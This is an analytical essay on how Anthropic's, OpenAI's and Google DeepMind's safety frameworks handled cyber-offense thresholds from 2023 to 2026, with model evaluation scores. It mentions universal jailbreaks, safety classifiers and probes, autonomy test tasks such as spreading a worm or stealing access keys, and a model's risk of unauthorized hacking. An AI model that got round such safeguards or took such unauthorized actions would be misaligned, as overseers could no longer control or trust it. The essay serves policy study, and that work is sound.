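# Cyber offense in frontier AI safety frameworks: why binding thresholds came late, 2023 to 2026

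## How safety frameworks work and what makes a threshold binding

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. Nearly all of them cover help with biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyber offense, the use of a model to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems.

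By May 2025 Anthropic had a rule that obliged it to add specified safeguards to any model that might help amateurs build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it had put those safeguards on a model it was selling. On cyber offense it had promised only to keep studying the risk. The explanation for why binding thresholds for cyber offense came so much later depends partly on what counts as binding, because a company can name a risk, and even set a threshold for it, without having to do anything.

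### Where the idea came from

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that a conditional rule could suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it far too early to worry. Work would continue unless tests found a dangerous capability, in which case it would halt until the protections caught up. METR also expected such a policy to show a company which protections to build first, and it hoped that companies' trial and error would give regulators tested rules to draw on. It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. After readers worried that the policies might be taken as a substitute for regulation, METR edited its text in October 2023 to say that they were not.

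The British government also issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling" that October, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds for severe risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more joined later, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had still not published a framework.

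### The if-then rule

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described the common structure in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

Writing such a rule starts with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, how they would do it, and which part of the task they can't do today. Karnofsky's example is a would-be attacker who lacks expert advice on making a chemical or biological weapon. A chatbot that could give that advice would remove the obstacle. The threat model is the basis for a capability threshold, a level of ability described in advance. In this case, the chatbot crosses the threshold when its advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically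 damaging weapon.

Developers then have to test whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give determined amateurs a model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they built the weapon. Developers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless substance or, far more often, sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier version probably cannot do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Developers can therefore leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near. A low score can also mislead, because the same model may do better with other prompts, further training or more tools, so testers have to work to get its best performance.

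Most of the safeguards that follow either limit what users can get out of the model or protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The weights need protection because anyone with a copy can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Developers differed more over what they would do when a model crossed a threshold than over the thresholds themselves. In 2024, according to Karnofsky's comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic tied specific protections to specific levels, while Google DeepMind listed possible protections and would choose among them case by case. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Most pause commitments contain discretionary wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),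 so even a stated condition can leave the developer free to continue. A threshold is binding only when the developer's own policy or the law requires the developer to apply named safeguards or hold the model back.

### A binding rule at work: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name that echoes the US biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from more capable non-state attackers.

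Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), a model reached the threshold for ASL-3 if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them. Anthropic required ASL-3 at that point because the capability could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and because it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve by as much.

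The policy also put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were.

That clause mattered in the spring of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tested below the threshold but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 for its next top model before knowing whether the model would need it. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better still, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concludes that the company could not rule out the need for the higher level. Anthropic announced the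 release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic called the move a precaution and left open reversing it if further tests cleared the model, but its own policy required ASL-3 for as long as the question was unresolved.

The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Vetted users with legitimate work could get exemptions from them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that reliably get past a model's protections, and planned to retrain the classifiers on variants of the reported jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* also describes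 more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the model's weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, slowing the transfer gives the company time to notice a theft.

The rule changed how Anthropic released a model before anyone had established that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it also amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone, from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic described the revision as minor, which it may have been, but the company did not need anyone outside it to agree.

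### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw in an online shop can illustrate the basic terms of cyber offense. Suppose the shop shows each invoice at a web address that ends in the order number. A customer changes the last digit and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases, because the shop's software never checks who is requesting the invoice. A thief who notices this flaw can write an exploit, which here is a short program that runs through all the order numbers and copies the whole customer list. The flaw is called a zero-day while the software's maker is unaware of it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. If the customer reports the flaw, the maker can write a patch, in this case one added check, but each shop stays exposed to the flaw until it installs the patch.

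The customer and the thief needed the same skill, and a model with that skill can help either of them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

Uplift is the extra ability or saving that a model gives an attacker compared with the tools already available. A model might save a professional programmer an afternoon but give someone who cannot program the entire attack. Uplift depends heavily on the baseline, and developers chose different ones. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold constant, but under a test like Meta's, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold simply because a competitor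 has already released something as capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies this dependence on competitors' releases in several companies' policies.

### Five steps from silence to a required stop

A framework can treat a risk in any of five ways, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Step | Treatment of the risk | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not mentioned | Cyber offense in the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company | Nobody, unless a law covers the risk |
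| 2 | Monitored, with no threshold | Cyber operations in Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | Executives and the board, who can insist that the study takes place |
| 3 | A threshold that prompts only review | Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for software tasks that take a person two to eight hours | Executives and the board, who can insist on the review but need not act on it |
| 4 | A threshold with recommended safeguards | Anthropic's 2026 advice that the industry protect the most capable models from theft by states | Executives, who choose whether to follow it; the board can press them |
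| 5 | A threshold with required safeguards or a stop | Anthropic's CBRN rule of 2024 | Executives, who must comply; the board, which can refuse to relax the rule; a regulator, where the law makes companies keep to their frameworks |

Only the fifth step is binding. Regulators can enforce little at the middle steps, even under a law like California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. They can hold a company only to what it wrote, so a company that promised to study a risk is required only to study it.

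Management holds most of the power inside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that competitors' models already pose. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

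The same people can change the rule. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The largest rewrite, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's argument that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals, and that companies have a reason not to admit crossing a threshold if the consequences are heavy. They accept much of this but warn that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones.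 The rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons as a firm commitment but moved stronger security against states into the recommendations, so a single policy can be more binding for some risks and safeguards than for others.

A company can also delay a model without a rule that requires it to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that without better safeguards the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. By then, Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have required the delay or prevented the company from ending it early.

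In October 2024, developers were on different steps. Anthropic had cyber offense on step 2. OpenAI's framework already barred the release of any model that still rated above "medium" for cyber risk after safeguards, which is step 5 on paper, although no OpenAI model received a High cyber rating until 2026. Google DeepMind had defined cyber levels but had not fixed which protections went with them, which puts it around step 3 or 4. The claim that developers held back from binding cyber thresholds therefore fits Anthropic closely and the other two only in part. These differences are hard to see because the frameworks use similar terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds are often so hard to compare or audit that a company can claim commitments similar to its competitors' while acting on weaker triggers.

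## The first frameworks of 2023: Anthropic's general levels and OpenAI's graded cyber scale

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks three months apart, and both named cyber offense as a possible cause of catastrophe. Anthropic covered it under a general definition of dangerous misuse and specified no test for cyber offense. OpenAI described four levels of cyber ability and promised not to release a model that remained at either of the top two after safeguards.

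### Cyber misuse in Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic thought these could come from people misusing a model, such as individuals using it to help create CBRN or cyber threats, or from a model acting and spreading on its own.

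The definition of ASL-3 was more general and did not refer to any particular field. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if access to it, compared with access to search engines and textbooks, would substantially increase the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe. It could do so by giving more people a dangerous ability, making attacks cheaper or enabling new methods. A model that greatly helped hackers could in principle have met this definition, which would have made the safeguards mandatory.

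Anthropic had not yet decided which cyber abilities would count as too dangerous. For both CBRN and cyber risks, it planned to work out who might attack what and how, define the abilities that would raise the risk too far, and then design tests to give warning of those abilities. It started with biological weapons and expected to work with cyber experts "in the near future". It said it had focused its tests on the catastrophes that it thought likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable assessments. Either reason could explain why biology came before cyber offense, but Anthropic did not say which one applied.

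Cybersecurity did appear among the conditions for releasing a model that had already reached ASL-3. World-class experts would have to try, and fail, to get catastrophic help from the model with its safeguards on. The topics they tested had to include cybersecurity, and Anthropic expected each topic to take at least dozens of hours. A model that reached ASL-3 because of its knowledge of biology would therefore still have had to pass a cyber test before release. A footnote also let Anthropic move a model back down to ASL-2 if society's defenses, such as cyber defenses, improved.

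Anthropic mentioned cyberattacks again in its early sketch of ASL-4. It guessed that a model might belong there once AI accounted for most of the national security risk in an important field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. By then, security professionals discussing cybersecurity would mostly mean attacks that used AI. This would have been a poor threshold, because Anthropic could have confirmed it only after such attacks had become common. Anthropic expected its ideas about the higher levels to change a great deal.

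The policy's most concrete hacking tasks were in its tests of autonomy. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One required the model to write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and spread it across a poorly protected network. Another required it to break into a mock version of the service through which customers' software uses Claude. A third required it to build a convincing copy of that service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the ASL-3 threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, so passing these three would have been enough. But Anthropic, which called the tasks placeholders, chose them to test whether a model could gather resources and survive on the internet without human help, not how much it would help a criminal.

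### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI gave each category its own scale from Low to Critical and explained each level.

| Level | What the model can do in cyber offense | OpenAI's reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It gives useful help only with work other than programming, such as translation or data analysis, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack. | This work does hold attackers up, but the skills involved are not very specialized. |
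| Medium | It makes attackers much more productive, for example with a time saving of more than 2x, at key tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network or staying undetected. | Carrying out an attack is a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience. A model that speeds up or stands in for a professional would lead to more or better attacks. |
| High | With tools, it finds high-value exploits against well-defended targets and shows that they work, without human help. Alternatively, it carries out a whole operation alone from a detailed plan. | High-value exploits are scarce and easy to put to use, so attackers of many skill levels would benefit. Full automation would greatly accelerate professional attacks. |
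| Critical | With tools, it finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software, without human help. Alternatively, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal. | A single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. New kinds of attack are the most serious because they are rare and hard to predict. |

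A model could be good at finding flaws and still rate Low. OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out at that level because it thought the harm came from building an exploit and using it on a target, not from finding individual flaws. For the online shop that never checks who is requesting an invoice, a model that only noticed the missing check would rate Low. A model that helped the thief write and run the data-stealing program in less than half the time would rate Medium.

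Finding flaws began to count at the High level, but only if the model could also turn them into valuable exploits. OpenAI's example was an exploit that breaks into an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. OpenAI argued that attackers could already buy weaker abilities cheaply, so a model that supplied those would not remove a real obstacle.

### Classifying a model that halves an expert's time

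Suppose a new model cuts the time a security professional needs to turn a published flaw into a working attack from eight hours to four. The model cannot finish an operation alone, so the professional still has to choose the target, correct the model's mistakes and decide what to do once inside.

Medium fits this model best, although not perfectly. The model is above Low because it gives real help with a programming part of the attack, and below High because it cannot work without a person. However, OpenAI's example was a saving of more than 2x, and this model saves exactly 2x. It also does so on only one task, while the definition refers to several. OpenAI offered the figure only as an example, so its staff would have had to use their judgment.

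The scale also had a gap. A model that cut the eight hours to six would give too much help for Low and arguably too little for Medium.

OpenAI could have released the Medium model without safeguards against cyber misuse. If a later version could carry out the whole attack alone from the professional's written plan, it would have reached High, and OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards lowered the rating.

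### The rule attached to the scale

OpenAI planned to rate every model twice. It would first test versions without safeguards, including some trained further for a particular kind of misuse, to approximate the worst case. It would then repeat the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the second rating was Medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. Work to make the model safer could continue even if the rating was above High.

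If a model was rated High before safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten its security against theft of the model. The company was also supposed to act when it expected a model to reach High or Critical. The framework did not prescribe the safeguards that would lower a rating, but suggested that restricting a model to trusted users might be enough.

OpenAI used cyber offense to show how the rule would work at the top of the scale. In its scenario, staff discover a better way to prompt models and realize that the next model will probably reach Critical for cybersecurity within six months. After the chief executive accepts the forecast, OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep its rating at High or below, strengthens security to prevent its theft, and has an outside auditor check the result.

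On paper, OpenAI had a binding cyber threshold by the end of 2023, with the same release rule for cyber offense as for biological weapons. The weakness was in the measurement. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and said it would refine them. It published a scorecard that rated cybersecurity Low, but only as an illustration, with the letter X in place of test scores. In one sample test, security professionals would look for bugs in badly configured web servers, and OpenAI would measure how many more they found with GPT's help.

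OpenAI applied the rule itself. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff made recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions. The group could not block a decision, although the board could reverse it.

### Mowshowitz's objection to the thresholds

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the framework but argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds were too high. For cyber offense, he objected to requiring a model to find exploits in all software projects. He wanted "all" changed to "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of", and the other half of the definition changed to cover new attacks on many well-defended targets. He warned that a model that met OpenAI's definition might be able to take control of the computer systems that civilization depends on, and he did not think the company should train such a model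 at all.

The wording supports him. On a literal reading, a model that could break into nearly every program in the world would not meet the first half of the definition if it failed on a few. It could still reach Critical by devising new attacks when given a general goal, but by then it would already be extremely dangerous.

Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI had set the High threshold too high. He imagined a GPT-5 that let many people with ordinary technical skill carry out high-value exploits that had been beyond them. Because they would still have to guide the model repeatedly, the model would fall short of High, and OpenAI's rule would allow its release. He thought such a release called for caution at the least, since attackers would get the model at the same time as defenders of important systems.

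This seems to me the more serious problem for the period that followed, because it concerns models much closer to those OpenAI was then building.

OpenAI's scale for CBRN weapons did cover this kind of help. A model reached High if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a known threat. The cyber scale had no equivalent criterion, so a model that needed human involvement could not move from Medium to High, no matter how many people it helped.

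Mowshowitz also objected to the development rule, which let OpenAI keep training a model with Critical abilities as long as safeguards brought its rating down to High. He argued that such a model would be dangerous even during training, and that OpenAI should stop while reaching Critical was still only a risk. The framework partly addressed this concern, because a forecast of Critical was enough to halt training. But training could resume once the safeguards were ready, so OpenAI could still have ended up with a model with Critical abilities. Even so, he thought the cyber thresholds were "in a relatively good state" and was much harsher about the CBRN ones.

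### The ratings OpenAI gave its models

Mowshowitz presumed that GPT-4 would rate Medium for cybersecurity. Eight months later, OpenAI rated the newer GPT-4o Low. Its evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to obtain a hidden string. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers 172 challenges at high-school, college and professional level. The model had common hacking tools and ten attempts at each one. It often chose a sensible first approach and could fix mistakes in its code, but it tended not to try another approach when the first failed. Sometimes it printed files so large that they filled its working memory.

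Scores rose with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In January 2025, OpenAI (2025) still rated one of these, o3-mini, Low. The following month, OpenAI's *deep research system card* gave a Medium rating to deep research, a system that searches the web and compiles reports. Two days later, OpenAI (2025) rated GPT-4.5 Low. It was the company's largest language model, but it did worse than the reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

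| Model | Cyber rating | High-school puzzles solved | College puzzles solved | Professional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Low | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Low | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research without web access, February 2025 | Medium | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research with web access, February 2025 | Medium | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Low | 53% | 16% | 2% |

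The scores are only roughly comparable. OpenAI gave the later models twelve attempts per puzzle instead of ten and revised the set of puzzles. Web access also inflated deep research's results, because the system sometimes found published solutions to the puzzles. When OpenAI removed the attempts where this happened, its single-try success rate on professional puzzles fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and web access no longer made a clear difference.

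OpenAI used these scores as indicators of a possible level, and the Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the evidence and decided the rating, as OpenAI explained in the o3-mini card. The group had to infer a lot from the scores, because OpenAI had defined Medium by how much faster a model made human attackers, but the puzzles measured what a model could solve by itself. None of the four system cards reports a cyber test that timed professionals with and without the model.

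OpenAI acknowledged that the puzzles differ from real attacks. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is a flaw to find, has a hint about where to start and runs little risk. A real attacker may have to combine several flaws over a long operation, avoid detection and work out which weaknesses matter. For these reasons, OpenAI did not believe releasing deep research posed a significant risk to the public. It also warned that the model's scores were probably lower bounds, since better tools or prompting could improve them.

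To prepare for models that might reach High, OpenAI planned to build a cyber range, a simulated network for testing whether a model could carry out an entire attack. It was also studying how much its models helped defenders. That benefit did not affect the cyber rating, but OpenAI said it might influence later decisions.

Deep research's Medium rating did not prevent its release, and no model reached the level at which the cyber rule would have blocked its release. OpenAI replaced the beta scale in April 2025. The first models it released under the new version, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High for cybersecurity either, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*.

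## October 2024: Anthropic lists cyber operations for study without a threshold

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. The 2023 version had required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. In the new version, Anthropic required stronger safeguards only for two named capabilities, help with CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. It put cyber operations, and nothing else, on a separate list of capabilities that required "significant investigation".

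Version 2.0 formally weakened the policy's treatment of cyber offense. The old general rule could have covered hacking, but under the new version no level of hacking ability could trigger ASL-3 by itself. Anthropic also dropped the 2023 requirement that every ASL-3 model pass a cyber test before release. The new safeguards only had to withstand misuse of "the capability in question". These changes mattered less in practice because Anthropic had never worked out how much hacking ability would meet the old definition.

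### The wording of the entry

Anthropic defined cyber operations as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Attackers need a chain when one flaw is not enough, for instance when one lets them into a phone's web browser and they need a second to reach the rest of the phone.

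The definition covers only the most serious cyber offense. Copying an online shop's customer list is neither sophisticated nor destructive, while spending months unnoticed inside a power company's network and then shutting down its equipment is both. Many cases fall in between, and Anthropic gave no measure for "significantly" or "sophisticated" that would settle them.

Anthropic called the promised work "ongoing assessment". It would consult experts in cyber operations about how models could help attackers and defenders. It would also test its models, either before or after release, and publish any notable results alongside its reports on other capabilities. In a footnote, Anthropic said it hoped to publish updates about every six months.

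Anthropic also said it would consider two ways of releasing a model with advanced cyber abilities, but it did not commit to either. With tiered access, vetted users such as security firms get abilities that the general public does not. With phased deployment, a small group gets the model first and others follow if nothing goes wrong. Both could give defenders a head start.

Anthropic could release a model before testing it for cyber operations, whereas the rule for CBRN weapons put the burden of proof on the company.

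### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic said it had not set a threshold because it did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should go with it. It also said that by the time models had these abilities, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders were using the same abilities. It intended to settle both matters in a later version of the policy. Anthropic said it had chosen its priorities after commissioning research and consulting experts, forecasters and other companies.

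The second reason most clearly distinguishes cyber operations from CBRN weapons, where Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". A model that finds a software flaw can also help to patch it, while advice on producing a pathogen does much less for the people who would have to treat the victims. This difference is real, but Anthropic offered no evidence in the policy about how much defenders would gain or how soon, so it gave little basis for expecting a benefit rather than just considering one possible.

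The first reason is weaker, because Anthropic had similar doubts about risks for which it did set thresholds. In a footnote to the CBRN threshold, it said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", so it kept a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger protections and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes. It also set a threshold for automated AI research while leaving some of the required safeguards for later. Anthropic could have set a provisional threshold for cyber offense too, with a private list of worrying abilities.

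Anthropic had to add safeguards if it was unsure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but uncertainty about cyber operations led only to more study.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a different "main reason" for the missing threshold: the company did not know whether a single cyberattack was likely to be catastrophic by the policy's standard. A version of this doubt had appeared in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but not in the October 2024 entry. The three reasons are compatible, but they would require different evidence to resolve, and Anthropic did not say what evidence would be enough for any of them.

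### No change in versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic revised the policy to version 2.1 on 31 March 2025, five and a half months after the cyber entry first appeared. It split its threshold for AI research into two levels and added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. It expected that CBRN threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet written. Anthropic left the cyber entry's wording unchanged, including the hope of an update every six months.

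Anthropic set its new CBRN threshold before it could specify the stronger safeguards that the capability would need, which makes it harder to accept unclear safeguards as a sufficient reason for having no cyber threshold.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and again left the cyber entry unchanged. The change that might have mattered most had come in March, when Anthropic committed, according to its summary of the revision, to re-evaluating its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards. It made such a move on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. This gave Anthropic an occasion to reconsider cyber offense, but any reconsideration produced no cyber threshold, and the company published no further version of the policy until February 2026.

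### How Anthropic tested its models

Anthropic tested models more thoroughly than the entry required. It relied mostly on capture-the-flag challenges, many of them made with Pattern Labs, a security company later renamed Irregular. The challenges covered five main skills: breaking into websites, defeating encryption, taking over vulnerable programs on a remote server, working out what a compiled program does, and moving through a network of several machines. The partners scored each challenge's difficulty from 0 to 10 and sorted the challenges into easy, medium, hard and expert. Models usually had 30 attempts at each.

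Anthropic paid most attention to the network challenges, because they come closest to a real operation. It treated the other skills mainly as signs of lesser harms, such as ransomware. It also used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions, to compare its models with other companies' models.

Anthropic later said its cyber testing began in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* mentions earlier joint assessments of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Looking back on 2024, Anthropic called it a "zero to one" year for AI in cybersecurity, but judged that its models did not yet substantially raise national security risks.

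Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for its predecessor. It failed all four custom network challenges. Anthropic did not run the hardest tests because neither of its two conditions for running them was met. Either a model had to succeed at medium difficulty in network attacks, in taking over remote programs and in at least one other skill, or experts had to judge that it would significantly help unskilled attackers.

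The same model did much better with a tool called Incalmo, which handled the low-level details of an attack. Anthropic tested this setup on three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each, and in two of them the model stole all the target data at least once in five tries. Anthropic thought this posed no immediate danger, since Incalmo did not work outside such scenarios, but called it a "foreshadowing" of the role that models might soon play in attack and defense.

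According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones, and did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three ranges. Its medium-level successes included one network challenge, one remote program and one website. On a literal reading, these successes met the condition Anthropic had set in February, but that condition required only harder tests, which Anthropic had now run, and no safeguards.

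Anthropic's test categories add up to 58 challenges, while Irregular reports 48. Both say Opus 4 solved 31, so its success rate was either 53% or 65%, depending on which total is correct.

| Model | Cybench result | Anthropic's conclusion about cyber offense |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Solved 15 of 34 challenges at least once | Too little success at medium difficulty to run the hardest tests |
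| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Solved 22 of 39 | No catastrophically risky capabilities |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Solved 18 of 35 at least once | Incremental improvement |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Succeeded in 82% of attempts | No catastrophically risky capabilities |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Succeeded in 93% of attempts | Meaningfully useful to attackers and defenders; new safeguards needed |

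The last two results use a stricter measure than the first three. A model that solves a challenge once in 30 attempts gets full credit on the older measure but only about 3% on the newer one. By the older measure, Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran.

### What followed from the results

For most of this period, the results led to no new safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic concluded in May and again in November 2025 that its models had no catastrophically risky cyber capabilities, but it had not said what score would have led to a different conclusion. It attributed the models' progress to general improvements in coding and in working on long tasks.

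Anthropic's tests for biological weapons did have such scores. In one, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic decided in advance that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. It also treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, and an improvement of 2.8 times or less as acceptable. Participants with the model averaged 50% in one group and 57% in another, about 2.1 times as high as those without it. Someone who disagreed with Anthropic's decision could compare these results with the cutoffs. The cyber tests in the same system card had no such cutoffs, only conditions for running further tests.

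The missing threshold also led Anthropic to test less for cyber offense. In August 2025, describing its tests of Opus 4.1, Anthropic noted that the policy had no formal cyber threshold and required only ongoing assessment, which was meant to lead to one. It wrote: "As such, we only ran a subset of our evaluations for the cyber domain." Opus 4.1 was a small upgrade, and Anthropic had also cut back on biological tests by skipping trials with human participants, but it gave the missing threshold as the reason for running fewer cyber evaluations.

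The cyber sections also seem to have received less scrutiny. In the card for Opus 4, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time. Six months later, it reported the same "first" for Opus 4.5 in almost identical words. The mistake is small, but it was in the paragraph explaining why the model was not dangerous.

Anthropic's assessment changed in February 2026 with Opus 4.6. The model solved 45 of 49 challenges in the company's tests, including all five network challenges. Anthropic declared Cybench saturated because scores were too close to the maximum to measure further progress. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing the model and used it to find previously unknown flaws in real software. By then Anthropic had caught criminals and a state-sponsored group using its models in real attacks.

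Anthropic responded by introducing probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, to catch misuse faster. It also said it might block malicious traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this could get in the way of legitimate security research. Anthropic acted without a threshold, but it chose the timing and the measures itself, and nothing in the policy would have stopped it from releasing the model without them.

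### Whether the promised updates appeared

Anthropic published cyber results in February, May, August and November 2025 and in February 2026, more often than every six months, the interval it had hoped for. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, which Anthropic wrote with Pattern Labs and released in July 2025, describes models as approaching human-level offense in some scenarios. It also reports that Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when one failed. OpenAI had noticed a year earlier that GPT-4o was weak at this.

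These were reports on particular models. Anthropic had also promised to work toward deciding where the threshold should be and what safeguards it should require, but there is much less evidence of progress on that. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy has no entry on cyber operations between October 2024 and February 2026. The system cards describe two threats that Anthropic was studying: unskilled attackers carrying out many more attacks, and poorer states gaining the abilities of the most advanced hacking groups. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic labeled these threats "ASL-3" and "ASL-4", which looked like a draft of two thresholds. It dropped the labels in November, saying it had used them only for convenience.

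Meanwhile, the first of these threats no longer matched the policy's definition. The entry covered sophisticated and destructive attacks, but Anthropic was also looking at large numbers of simple ones. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic estimated the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, most of it from incidents that each fall far short of a catastrophe. A model that increased this total by half could do enormous damage without carrying out an attack of the kind the entry described. Anthropic did not revise the definition, although its research had revealed this serious problem.

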